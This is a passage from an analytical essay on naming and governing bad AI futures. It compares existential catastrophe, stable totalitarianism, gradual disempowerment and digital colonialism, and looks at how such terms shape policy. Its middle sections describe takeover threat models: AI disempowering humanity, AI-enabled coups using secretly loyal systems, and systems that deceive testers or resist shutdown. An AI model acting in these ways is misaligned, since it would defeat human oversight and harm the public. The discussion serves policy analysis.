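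If there is a 2 per cent chance that anyone will build a machine that reads thoughts, and a 90 per cent chance that employers would then abuse it, the chance of abuse is 1.8 per cent. A reader who has just finished a chapter on the abuse is likely to remember the 90 per cent and overestimate the risk.

Even careful people can mistake their choice of scenarios for evidence about the future. The Centre for Future Generations assigned no likelihoods to its scenarios, yet its press release, *‘Business-as-usual’ AI future is impossible, warns new scenario analysis*, points out that every scenario involves major change. That follows from which scenarios the team chose to write. The centre also argues that existing AI is capable enough to transform work and politics, which may be true, but it needs evidence about jobs and elections to support that claim.

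Nordmann also objects to ethicists' priorities. The Soft Machines blog post *Against nanoethics* quotes his view that "ethical concern is a scarce resource and must not be squandered on incredible futures". Armin Grunwald, who also writes on the ethics of technology, cites a later version of the charge, that ethicists were discussing mind-reading devices while neglecting gradual developments that mattered more.

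David Guston's account of anticipation is one reply to the charge of false prediction. If scenarios are practice in responding to change, participants need not believe in any of them. The reply works less well against the charge of wasted attention, since practice takes time too. Guston's centre also tried to exclude incredible futures. Selin (2014), in *Negotiating Plausibility*, describes how its NanoFutures project considered only plausible visions of nanotechnology and then asked a range of interested people to assess them. But the centre had trouble defining "plausible", and *Understanding “plausibility* (2019) finds that scholars still disagree about it. In a set of slides, Guston (2012) also asks "Plausible to whom?" and what to do about events that nobody would have considered plausible.

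Lazar responds by keeping conditional reasoning about the future, but he would confine it to a "technological horizon", the futures that people can reasonably understand from today's AI and institutions. Within that horizon, the task is to identify particular hazards and opportunities instead of predicting how everything will turn out. For example, if AI agents become reliable and a few large platforms still dominate the economy, the agents will tend to concentrate power further. Someone who doubts either condition can still accept the conditional claim, and a developer can use it to design agents that answer to their users.

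He also denies that concern for future harms must reduce concern for present ones, and calls this an empirical question. He may well be right about public concern, but a regulator has limited staff hours. To divide them between a present harm and one that would occur only under some condition, the regulator needs some idea of how likely that condition is, and a conditional claim does not provide it.

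Lazar's horizon is also hard to locate. He suspects that even transformative AI lies within it, because such AI will probably resemble current systems and social structures are fairly stable. Yet he defines transformative AI as causing rapid, radical change in almost every sector of society. The more transformative it is, the less anyone can rely on today's institutions to predict its effects. He accepts part of this, and suggests that the more modest task for such AI is to work out which existing theories and institutions would stop working.

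### How accurate foresight has to be

How accurate a forecast a government needs depends on the measure it is considering. If a measure costs C and would prevent a loss of L, and the government would learn nothing by waiting, the measure is worth taking when the probability of the loss exceeds C/L. Suppose training a team of inspectors costs €1 million and would prevent a loss of €20 million. The threshold is 5 per cent, so a forecaster who puts the probability at 10 per cent and one who puts it at 60 per cent should give the same advice. If the measure is instead a moratorium that costs €8 million and would prevent the same loss, the threshold rises to 40 per cent and the two should give opposite advice. Nobody's record of forecasting AI is good enough to settle such a disagreement with confidence.

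How much an error in predicting a system's arrival matters depends on the decision being made. If inspectors need three years of training, a government should start training them now whether the system they will inspect is two years away or three. But a temporary rule that lapses after two years would be useless if the system arrived in the third year.

In later work Nordmann argued that societies cope with surprises better when they take little for granted, have adaptable institutions and learn quickly. The Delphi panel's preference for well-resourced enforcement is consistent with this. A competent enforcement office would be useful in most of the centre's five scenarios, though it might be overwhelmed in the fastest. A government can therefore justify staffing one without knowing which scenario is closest to the truth.

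## Names for the futures to avoid

A government that prepares for several scenarios still has to decide which outcomes it wants to avoid. Researchers have coined many terms for bad futures with AI, and people often use these terms interchangeably. But some refer to an *end state*, a lasting condition of society such as a dictatorship that nobody can overthrow, while others refer to a route to one, such as a coup.

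Confusing a condition with a way into it leads to bad inferences. Bankruptcy is a condition, and gambling is one way into it. Proving that a man gambles does not prove that he will go bankrupt, and stopping him does not protect him from a bad investment. Likewise, a coup can collapse within days, and a country whose army would never attempt one can still become a dictatorship.

### Catastrophe, dystopia and permanent tyranny

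The broadest name for an end state is *existential catastrophe*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote the first systematic account of existential risks in 2002. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) quotes his 2013 definition of such a risk as one that threatens the early extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential to develop in desirable ways. The second kind of catastrophe could happen even if everyone survived.

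In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) divides existential catastrophes into extinction, unrecoverable collapse (a world without civilisation) and *unrecoverable dystopia*, in which civilisation survives in a terrible form "with little or no value". He divides dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them. The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, gives examples of each kind in its entry on the subject.

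In an *undesired* dystopia, nobody wants the system but no one can end it alone. The blogger Scott Alexander imagined a society with two rules: everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must join in killing anyone who breaks either rule. Every citizen hates the system but obeys it out of fear of the others. In an *enforced* dystopia, some people want the system and impose it on the rest, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

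A *desired* dystopia is one that most of its inhabitants want. Bostrom's example is a world that gradually hands everything over to digital minds that have no conscious experience. These minds might insist that their lives were wonderful, but they would be unable to enjoy them.

People who agree on every fact about a future can still disagree about whether it has "little or no value", because that depends on their moral theory. A utilitarian who wants as much happiness as possible might call a future a dystopia even if everyone in it always lived as well as the most privileged people in rich countries do today, because a far happier world was possible. Someone who cares mainly about preventing suffering might not mind Bostrom's unconscious world.

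*Stable totalitarianism* is easier to recognise. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argued that totalitarian regimes had been fragile mainly because a leader's successors often relaxed his policies, and because freer, richer countries showed people an alternative. Longer lifespans and a world government, both on MacAskill's list of routes to lock-in, could remove these weaknesses. Caplan guessed at a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within the next thousand years and last at least a thousand.

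If such a government fell after a thousand years and people recovered, it would meet Caplan's standard for a lasting tyranny without being an existential catastrophe. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, count a totalitarian regime as an existential outcome only if it is stable and nobody can remove it.

### Takeovers and slow collapse

*Loss of control* usually means that AI systems take power from people. Barnett and Scher's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) defines it as AI disempowering humanity in pursuit of goals that conflict with humanity's collective interests. Barnett and Scher think this would probably lead to human extinction. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to frontier AI development.

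In an *AI-enabled coup*, people seize power using AI systems that obey them. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described this risk in a 2025 report for Forethought. Anyone attempting a coup has always needed soldiers and officials, who may refuse, but military and administrative AI systems could replace them. The report identifies three dangers: systems built to be loyal to one leader, secret loyalties that a developer hides in systems others will use, and exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's at planning or hacking.

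If developers learned to make AI reliably obedient, loss of control would become less likely, but a human takeover could become easier, because a would-be dictator could have an army that never disobeyed. It would then matter a great deal whose orders the systems accepted and what they would refuse to do no matter who gave the order.

Kasirzadeh calls sudden disasters of this sort *decisive* risks. She argues that Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event overlooks *accumulative* existential risk, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. In her illustration, set in 2040, AI has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos have made public debate almost impossible, and surveillance has destroyed trust in government. An AI-driven cyberattack then blacks out power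 grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, governments cannot cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

A healthier society might have survived the same attack. The claim that this society could never recover is harder to defend, since civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, and cites how COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. Those connections explain why damage spreads, but they do not show that survivors could never rebuild. Grey and Segerie note that earlier research found permanent collapse possible but extremely unlikely.

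Kasirzadeh recommends central, international oversight of the most advanced AI to monitor decisive risks. For accumulative risks, she proposes a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for weaknesses across the banking system.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a route that needs neither a takeover nor a final shock. People become *disempowered* when they can no longer command resources or influence outcomes in any meaningful way. Bostrom had already described a slow existential catastrophe in 2002, in which competition wears away humanity's potential or its core values. Kulveit and colleagues explain in detail how AI could bring one about:

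1. Economies, states and cultures now produce much of what people want, though not automatically.
2. They do so partly because people steer them on purpose, for instance by voting, and partly because they depend on human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces that work and thought, people lose both kinds of influence.
4. Where these systems already reward harmful behaviour, AI can pursue the rewards more effectively.
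5. Losses spread between systems, because a company with more money can also buy more political influence.
6. If the losses go far enough in all of them together, people become disempowered, perhaps permanently, and may not even be able to support themselves.

The argument depends mostly on the second step. In the United States, workers have received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Businesses serve ordinary people because ordinary people have money, and most of them have money because businesses need their work. Governments also need people to pay taxes and soldiers willing to obey.

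The best evidence comes from countries where the government lives on oil revenue. Such governments need their citizens less, so they often have less reason to listen to them. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine based a 2025 series of essays on a similar comparison, calling the danger the *intelligence curse* after the "resource curse" that economists see in many countries rich in oil or minerals. If governments and companies earn their money from AI instead of people's work, they have less reason to pay for schools, health and anything else that makes people productive.

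Norway is an exception to the resource curse. It was a well-established democracy before it found oil, and it has remained one. Pensioners also fit the second step poorly, since most no longer work but have great political influence in many democracies because they vote. So a state's need for its citizens' labour is one of several supports for good government. No modern society has gone without that need, so it is unknown whether the other supports would hold on their own.

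In the intelligence curse, the people who own or control AI benefit, at least at first. Kulveit and colleagues think those people could eventually lose power too. They cite a comparison with English landowners, who entered the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs.

Disempowerment can be *relative* or *absolute*. In relative disempowerment, people may grow richer while their share of influence shrinks. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to many Indigenous cultures in North America, which have better tools than ever for making and sharing their art but remain marginal in the countries around them. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until some can no longer afford necessities. Rising wages would not rule this out. In one simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise during the early years of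 automation and collapse before machines have taken over every human task.

Governments could try to stop gradual disempowerment by taxing AI profits and sharing out the money. That would protect incomes, but citizens would then depend for their living on a state that no longer needed their taxes. A country that restricted AI instead might fall behind its rivals in wealth and military strength. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment, though they believe people can still intervene.

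### Would people fight back?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh describe positive feedback, in which each change encourages the next, but leave out negative feedback, in which a change provokes opposition that slows or reverses it. Jedlička expects people who lose jobs or freedoms to organise against AI, and those whose livelihoods depend on it to organise in its defence. Earlier examples of opposition include the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023, partly to win limits on the use of AI.

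He also doubts that disempowerment would be global, because the same technology could produce different results in different places. The European Union has strong traditions of workers' rights and social security, the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control of the economy, and the United States regulates AI lightly.

The objection is partly unfair to Kasirzadeh. Her scenario includes riots and wars, and her diagram of accumulating harm allows for temporary recoveries. But the conflict in her scenario only makes things worse, and no protest leads to a new law or a safer power grid. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance and give reasons it might fail, but they say little about what would make it succeed.

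A good reply on their behalf is that people may lose the means to resist as their reasons for resisting grow. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers. Suppose that AI does a share *s* of all work, that anger rises in proportion to *s*, and that workers' bargaining power is the share they still do, 1 − *s*. The pressure they can exert is then

s × (1 − s).

If workers' anger grows with the share of work AI does, and their bargaining power with the share people still do, the product of the two is 0.09 when AI does a tenth of the work, peaks at 0.25 when it does half, and falls back to 0.09 when it does nine-tenths. By then people are angrier than before, but a strike would disrupt few employers. The Luddites faced a similar weakness, since the British government could send about 12,000 soldiers against them. British workers won more through unions and votes over the following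 century, while factories still needed them.

Jedlička uses the term *social singularity* for a break in social life that occurs when people expect radically more advanced AI and react strongly enough to change its development before it arrives. In an invented model, if AI does only a fifth of the work but people expect it to do nine-tenths, their anger is 0.9 and their bargaining power is 0.8. Multiplying the two gives a pressure of 0.72, nearly three times the highest level they could reach by reacting only to what had already happened.

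So the disagreement depends largely on whether people act on the losses they expect while they can still prevent them. The model is crude, and it leaves out voting, which does not depend directly on having a job. Jedlička concedes that current protests are too small to stop AI from spreading, that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order, and that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest breaks out. He gives good reason to doubt a smooth, worldwide slide into disempowerment, but less reason to doubt that it could happen in countries where opposition is weak, or that a country that resisted successfully would come under pressure from others that had not.

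### Starting from present injustice

These accounts usually concern harm to humanity, or at least to the citizens of a country with advanced AI. Writers on *digital colonialism* begin with people who have little control over technology now. In a 2019 article about South Africa, Michael Kwet used the term for the power that American technology companies gain over other countries by controlling their software, hardware and networks. Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias coined a related term, *data colonialism*, for the way companies appropriate data about people's lives, which they compare to how earlier colonisers seized land. According to Iluobe and Selvan, Kenya's national AI strategy names data colonialism as a problem for government.

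These terms draw attention to who gains and who loses within humanity. Humanity could keep full control of AI while most countries had no say in it. The terms also cover harms in how companies make AI, which an account of disempowerment by future machines would leave out. In 2023 *Time* magazine reported that Kenyan workers earned less than $2 an hour labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse to help OpenAI build a safety filter.

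They also challenge the starting point of the gradual disempowerment argument. Kulveit and colleagues call today's economies and states "fairly aligned" with what people want, but add that they don't mean these systems are just. The claim is more convincing in Denmark than in a country whose lenders dictate its budget and whose phones all run on foreign software. People in such a country may feel that they lost influence over large systems long ago and that richer countries are about to experience the same thing.

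The term "digital colonialism" is too broad. It covers low pay, the collection of personal data and reliance on foreign cloud services, which have different causes and remedies. Colonial empires also ruled by force, whereas a ministry that buys foreign software usually chose it and gets something useful in return. The comparison is most persuasive where a country has no realistic alternative.

### The terms compared

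Kulveit and colleagues propose the early signs given for gradual disempowerment. Most of the other signs are inferences from how each process would work.

| Term | Kind | Who loses what | Mechanism | Speed | Reversible? | Possible early signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe | End state | Humanity loses its existence or its potential | Any | Any | No, by definition | Depend on the cause |
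| Unrecoverable dystopia | End state | Inhabitants lose most of what makes life valuable | Collective traps, force or mistaken wishes | Any | No, by definition | Widely wanted reforms keep failing |
| Stable totalitarianism | End state | Subjects lose nearly all freedom | Surveillance, loyal forces and no outside rivals | Could form in years and last for centuries | Very hard while the regime lasts | Permanent emergency powers; total surveillance |
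| Loss of control | Route | Humanity loses power, and perhaps life, to AI | AI pursues goals nobody intended | Usually sudden | Probably not | Systems deceive testers or resist shutdown |
| AI-enabled coup | Route | Citizens lose power to a small group | Obedient AI replaces people who could refuse orders | Days to months | Perhaps, if others act quickly | Military AI answers to one person |
| Accumulative existential risk | Route | Society loses resilience, then civilisation | Many harms, followed by a shock | Years, then days | Only before the collapse | Recovery from each crisis takes longer |
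| Gradual disempowerment | Route and end state | Nearly everyone loses influence | Institutions stop needing people | Years to decades | Early on; later perhaps not | Workers' share of income falls; AI makes more major decisions |
| Intelligence curse | Route | Ordinary people lose bargaining power to those who control AI | AI income replaces income from human work | Years to decades | Yes, if institutions are strong enough | Less spending on education and training |
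| Digital colonialism | Present condition and route | Poorer countries lose income and control over data and infrastructure | Foreign ownership and unequal bargaining | Already under way | Often, at a high cost | Changing supplier becomes more expensive |

Existential catastrophe and unrecoverable dystopia are irreversible by definition, so anyone who claims that either is coming has to show that the outcome would be permanent. The permanence of gradual disempowerment is a separate prediction, and people could accept the rest of the argument without it.

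Researchers sometimes merge terms that should be kept separate. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines "gradual loss of control" as disruptions that build up until a critical event triggers a catastrophe, which is close to Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk. It then illustrates the idea with a scenario of gradual disempowerment, in which AI takes people's jobs and leaves them unable to afford the basics. Kulveit and colleagues' argument about gradual disempowerment requires no critical event, so an agency watching for one could miss the whole process.

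Protecting people from one of these futures can expose them to another. A country that builds its own AI to escape digital colonialism gives its leaders some of what they would need for a coup. An international authority strong enough to stop dangerous AI projects everywhere would reduce the risk of losing control to machines, but it might be a step towards the world government that Caplan feared. Barnett and Scher rate their preferred plan, an international halt, as low-risk for loss of control and medium-risk for harmful lock-in.

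### Three hard cases

A population could be content but no longer govern itself. In such a future, everyone has a good income, excellent health care and plenty of company, including AI companions, and nine in ten people say in surveys that they are satisfied. People still vote, but parliament passes whatever laws its AI systems draft, and no politician understands those laws well enough to object.

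Kulveit and colleagues would call this relative disempowerment. They consider losing control over economic resources an enormous loss of human potential, even if nobody's life gets worse. It is probably not a dystopia by Ord's standard, since these lives seem to have a great deal of value. Someone who thinks only wellbeing matters might see nothing wrong with it.

People already delegate important decisions to judges and central banks, and few call that disempowerment, because parliaments can change the law. The contented population may have delegated decisions in the same way, on a larger scale. The survey cannot show whether it has, because people would give the same answers whether or not they could take their power back. It would be more informative to know whether parliament had tried to reject an AI-drafted law in the past ten years and, if so, what happened.

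The second case is an AI administration that is benevolent but unremovable. It keeps crime and corruption low, respects free speech and treats everyone fairly, but nobody can switch it off or overrule it. This could well be value lock-in. It is not loss of control as Barnett and Scher define it, because the AI's goals do not conflict with humanity's interests, although people have lost control in the ordinary sense. Nor is it totalitarian, since people may live as they please.

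The philosopher Philip Pettit has argued that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. On that view, the administration wrongs people however well it behaves. Someone who judges governments only by their results has reason to worry that the administration will develop a serious fault. If the chance of that is 1 in 1,000 each year, the chance of it happening within 500 years is about 39 per cent. Nobody could then remove the administration, whereas voters could remove an ordinary government with the same fault within a few years.

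But if people can remove a bad administration, they can also remove a good one and replace it with something worse. A defender of the AI administration would say that elected governments have started wars and persecuted minorities, and that the AI never has. Which risk is greater depends on how often people would replace a good administration with a worse one, how often the AI would develop a fault, and how easily people could correct either. People have centuries of evidence about elected governments and none about AI administrations, which is a strong reason not to make the first AI administration permanent.

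In the third case, a country of 50 million people depends permanently on foreign AI. Its hospitals, schools and tax offices all use systems from two companies abroad, and replacing them would cost more than the government could raise. Elections are free, and the services work well.

Terms that refer to humanity as a whole don't cover this case. Grey and Segerie reserve "catastrophic" for risks that affect roughly a tenth of the world's population, and this country has about 0.6 per cent of it. If the same thing happened across Africa, it would affect about 18 per cent, but anyone who assessed each country separately would never identify a catastrophe. "Gradual disempowerment" partly fits, since the citizens have less influence over how their institutions work. But some of that influence has passed to executives and officials in another country, and the term "digital colonialism" draws attention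 to them.

Dependence alone does not prove domination. Most countries buy their airliners from abroad, but few people consider them colonies of Boeing or Airbus. This country's position is worse if the suppliers, or the government that regulates them, can threaten to cut off service to its hospitals unless it changes its laws. Its position is better if the two suppliers compete and the country keeps usable copies of its own records.

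## How a shared name guides policy and how it misleads

People who coin a term such as "gradual disempowerment" usually hope to influence policy. For a name to have that effect, four things have to happen:

1. People connect signs they had noticed separately and treat them as one problem.
2. Groups with different values agree that they want to avoid it.
3. Officials use the name to define indicators and legal duties.
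4. People with power do something they would not otherwise have done.

In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker argues that people can suffer unfairly because their society has no concept for what is happening to them. Often the concept is missing because people like them have had little say in the society's vocabulary. One of her examples is Carmita Wood, who left her job at Cornell University in 1974 after a professor repeatedly molested her. The state refused her unemployment benefit because she seemed to have resigned for personal reasons. Wood then met other women with similar stories, and they and their supporters settled on the name "sexual harassment".

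American federal guidelines used the term "sexual harassment" by 1980, and in 1986 the Supreme Court recognised it as illegal discrimination. The name was not the only cause, since Congress had banned sex discrimination at work in 1964 and some women had sued before the term spread. These women also knew from experience what the term described. Nobody has lived through gradual disempowerment by AI, so its name rests on an argument about how the apparent signs of it are connected, and that argument may be wrong.

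Some experimental evidence suggests that imagining a future helps people recognise its harms. In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025), three kinds of harm made up 79 per cent of the answers from a control group. People who discussed stories about the technology gave more varied answers, including political harms that nobody in the other groups mentioned. The entropy of the answers rose from 2.3 to 3.7 bits, equivalent to going from 5 equally common kinds of harm to 13. But the experiment tested stories rather than names, and a longer list of harms is not necessarily more accurate.

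Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and technology policy at Harvard, explains how a vision of the future can become part of government. She calls such visions *sociotechnical imaginaries*. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, quote her definition: "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people expect science and technology to make possible. Shared hopes usually come with shared fears, so an imaginary can also include a bad future. When an agency has staff and money to monitor a feared outcome, that fear is harder to forget than one that appears only in essays.

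### Nuclear winter

"Nuclear winter" is probably the most successful name for a future to avoid. In 1982 Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that smoke from the fires of a nuclear war could block sunlight. The following year Richard Turco, who supplied the name, estimated with Carl Sagan and three colleagues that land temperatures could fall to between −15 and −25 °C after many large nuclear exchanges.

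People already knew that a nuclear war would kill hundreds of millions. The nuclear winter hypothesis added that a country could destroy its own harvests by attacking, even if its enemy never fired back, and that people in neutral countries could starve. People who cared only about their own nation's survival now had a reason to fear the same event as people who cared about all humanity.

Leaders used the idea of nuclear winter. In a 1985 interview, Ronald Reagan cited scientists' warnings that a nuclear war could "wipe out the earth as we know it", and compared the effects to the cold summer that followed a volcanic eruption in the nineteenth century. Mikhail Gorbachev said in 2000 that knowing about nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act. The world's stock of warheads peaked at about 70,000 in 1986 and then fell steeply.

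However, Gorbachev was speaking long afterwards about a decision that reflected well on him, and that decision had many other causes. The Soviet Union was struggling to pay for the arms race. Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons for years, and a large peace movement was demanding reductions. The American stockpile had already fallen by about a quarter from its 1967 peak before nuclear winter was proposed.

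A film may also have mattered. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) counts *The Day After*, a 1983 television drama about a nuclear attack on Kansas, among the films that mobilised the public. Reagan saw it in early October, several weeks before Sagan presented nuclear winter to the public, and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed".

The name did not determine the policy either. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, told Congress in 1985 that the possibility of nuclear winter supported the administration's existing plans, including missile defence. The treaty that Reagan and Gorbachev signed in 1987 bans ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, which inspectors could count, and does not mention nuclear winter. Nuclear winter probably strengthened the case for reductions, but the evidence cannot show how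 much it changed what either leader did.

### Whether talk of catastrophe crowds out present harms

Critics of existential-risk language fear that it draws attention away from harms AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Each treatment group read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while the control group read none.

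On a five-point scale, headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12, though the 0.12 rise was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Every group in the third experiment considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

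The result closest to distraction came from the second experiment, where headlines about existential risk lowered people's rating of how much immediate harms would matter by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After the same adjustment, this result just missed statistical significance (p = 0.051). In the third experiment the rating rose by 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. Hoes and Gilardi therefore have good grounds for saying that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, but their title makes a stronger claim.

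The experiments also measured answers given right after a few headlines, so they cannot show the effect of years of news coverage or how regulators divide their limited staff time between risks. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review from September 2026, therefore treats the result as evidence about individuals and leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and expertise.

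One argument that talk of existential risk distracts institutions is that it increases hype and investment. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions the causal claim, because ChatGPT's success could explain both the investment and the worry. Records of how agencies and funders divided their staff and money before and after they took up catastrophic risk would be better evidence than another opinion survey.

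An experiment in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) comes close to a partial replication. The researchers analysed answers from 815 Americans who had read several pages about AI. Most read neutral articles in one of two versions. For example, one version said nobody understands how models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other said nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". The wording had little or no effect on readers' views.

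Another 97 people read articles about catastrophic dangers. Afterwards they viewed AI's effect on society less favourably and had less confidence in safety testing, but their views on whether AI would replace human workers barely changed. This fits Hoes and Gilardi's result. The finding about safety testing is less reliable, because Hou and colleagues asked different questions about it before and after the reading and did not compare these readers with a control group.

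None of these experiments isolates the effect of a name. Researchers could do so by giving two groups the same description of a possible future, using the term "gradual disempowerment" in only one version. They could then ask both groups which later news stories belonged to the same problem and what they wanted officials to do about it.

### From concern to action

A frightening name can make people worry without making them act. When Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people, those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group, and those about AI's effects on jobs and children did best. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to care about dangers unlike anything they have experienced. In their view, the nuclear war film *The Day After* was different because many viewers remembered bombed cities.

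Some of the researchers come from campaigning organisations that want to know which messages work, but a second trial had a similar result. According to the EA Forum post *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, the Social Change Lab found in March 2026 that, of the AI harms presented to 3,467 British adults, human extinction did the least to make them willing to act. It scored 14 on an index where environmental harms scored 100 and job losses 58.

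Making a danger seem closer or more vivid may not help much. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a survey in which people who read that AI would threaten jobs by 2026 were not significantly more alarmed than those given 2030 or 2060. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) reports a climate experiment in which letters from an imagined person in the future raised support for climate policy no more than a factual report did.

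A specific claim about harm can do better than a shared name. *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions* describes an experiment in which 993 people gave their views on AI tools in education. Those told about the risk that unrestricted use would weaken quantitative skills stopped believing, on average, that the tools improved those skills. The information did not reduce their demand for the tools, but it increased their support for collective restrictions. Parents may reasonably want a rule for everyone while being unwilling to put their own child at a disadvantage. Campaigners who look only at what people buy or use would miss this support.

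### Assumptions that come with a word

*The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone, 2026) argues that officials bring in false assumptions when they describe AI in psychological terms. A company may say that its AI agent is "learning", for instance, and give it more authority after a good year, as it would a new employee. But the numbers that determine the model's behaviour are usually fixed once it is in use. A good record is evidence that the agent works under familiar conditions, but it doesn't show that the agent has developed a character the company can rely on when conditions change.

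Lasser-Chere and colleagues illustrate the problem with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which declared its love for a journalist in February 2023. Microsoft explained that long conversations could make the model "confused". It then limited the length of conversations and had the chatbot end them when users mentioned feelings. Lasser-Chere and colleagues think a statistical description would have made other remedies easier to see, such as software to detect unusual outputs. They admit that they cannot show that different words would have changed the engineering decisions, and that limiting the length of conversations makes sense on either description.

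Their reading of the EU's AI Act has the same weakness. The Act prohibits certain "purposefully manipulative" techniques, which they interpret as attributing intentions to software. Yet they also quote the Act's statement that a provider or deployer need not have intended significant harm. To show that the wording matters, they would need a case where it led a court or regulator to the wrong result.

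Names for bad futures can also mislead. "Loss of control" suggests that somebody has control now, and "takeover" suggests that an AI system wants power. People who adopt either term may accept its assumption without examining it. People who give a conditional argument a name can also forget the condition, which is the slide from "if" to "then" that Nordmann criticised.

Lasser-Chere and colleagues describe another danger, that two groups use the same word and each wrongly believes the other means the same thing by it. Suppose two governments promise to prevent "loss of control". One means that AI must not overthrow humanity, and the other means that every operator must be able to switch off every system. They will discover that they meant different things only when one accuses the other of breaking the promise.

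### Expectations that help to produce what they describe

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 for a false belief that leads people to make it true. His example was a sound bank that fails because its customers expect it to fail and withdraw their money. Calling AI development a "race" could similarly make it one.

Imagine two governments that can each show restraint or race ahead. Restraint is worth 10 to a government if the other is restrained too, but only 2 if the other races. Racing is worth 6 either way. A government that puts the chance of restraint by the other at *p* should show restraint if

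10p + 2(1 − p) > 6,

which is true when *p* is above one half. If both start at 60 per cent, both hold back. If talk of a race lowers their estimates to 40 per cent, both race, and each takes the other's behaviour as proof that the talk was right. Both end up with 6 instead of 10.

The example works only because mutual restraint is each government's best outcome. If each government did better by racing no matter what the other did, both would race even if people used a less alarming word. Advice to stop talking about a race therefore depends on an estimate of what each side would gain by holding back.

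National strategies can create a similar pressure. Oldenburg and Papyshev discuss Bareis and Katzenbach's earlier comparison of AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, all of which presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. Bareis and Katzenbach argue that such promises become self-reinforcing because investors expect returns and the public expects governments to deliver. A prediction of disaster could have a similar effect, because an official who believes that people will inevitably lose influence to AI has little reason to spend money on preserving that influence.

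### Who chooses the names

A few organisations with money and an audience can do much to decide which futures have names. To compare three influential views of AI, Oldenburg and Papyshev chose one text for each:

| Source | Main danger | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *The Problem* (2025) | Superintelligent AI wipes out humanity | International control, with an "off switch" for AI development |
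| The investor Marc Andreessen, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) | Fear and regulation cause stagnation | Free markets and faster innovation |
| Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), *Research Philosophy* (2022) | AI deepens existing injustice | Community control, including the right not to build a system |

In each case, the proposed remedy fits the named danger. Someone who accepts "extinction" as the name of the problem is already partly persuaded that an international halt is needed, and someone who accepts "stagnation" is partly persuaded of deregulation.

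Oldenburg and Papyshev also accuse all three of determinism, because each text presents the future as fixed unless people adopt its solution. This is unfair, at least to MIRI and DAIR, just as it would be unfair to call a doctor a fatalist for telling a patient he will die without surgery. The comparison also covers only one text from each camp, and Oldenburg and Papyshev say they do not know how these ideas reach policymakers. They can point to policies that resemble an imaginary, such as President Biden's 2023 order, which used computing power as a trigger for regulation. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so not every vision that enters policy becomes stable.

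Companies can also promote hopeful descriptions. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta's *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (2025) reports an experiment with 2,142 Americans in which positive messages about AI's environmental effects reduced support for regulation and increased support for subsidies.

People outside rich countries have less influence over the terms. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* criticises wealthy countries for treating existential risk as the most important danger, and points to the misinformation campaigns that had already troubled Kenya. Fricker's argument applies here, since people who help choose the vocabulary are more likely to find their own problems in it. Governments can ask for other descriptions before they settle on one. When the EU consulted on its draft AI Act, it received hundreds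 of responses, and groups described the problem in quite different ways.

### Whether it is enough to name what to avoid

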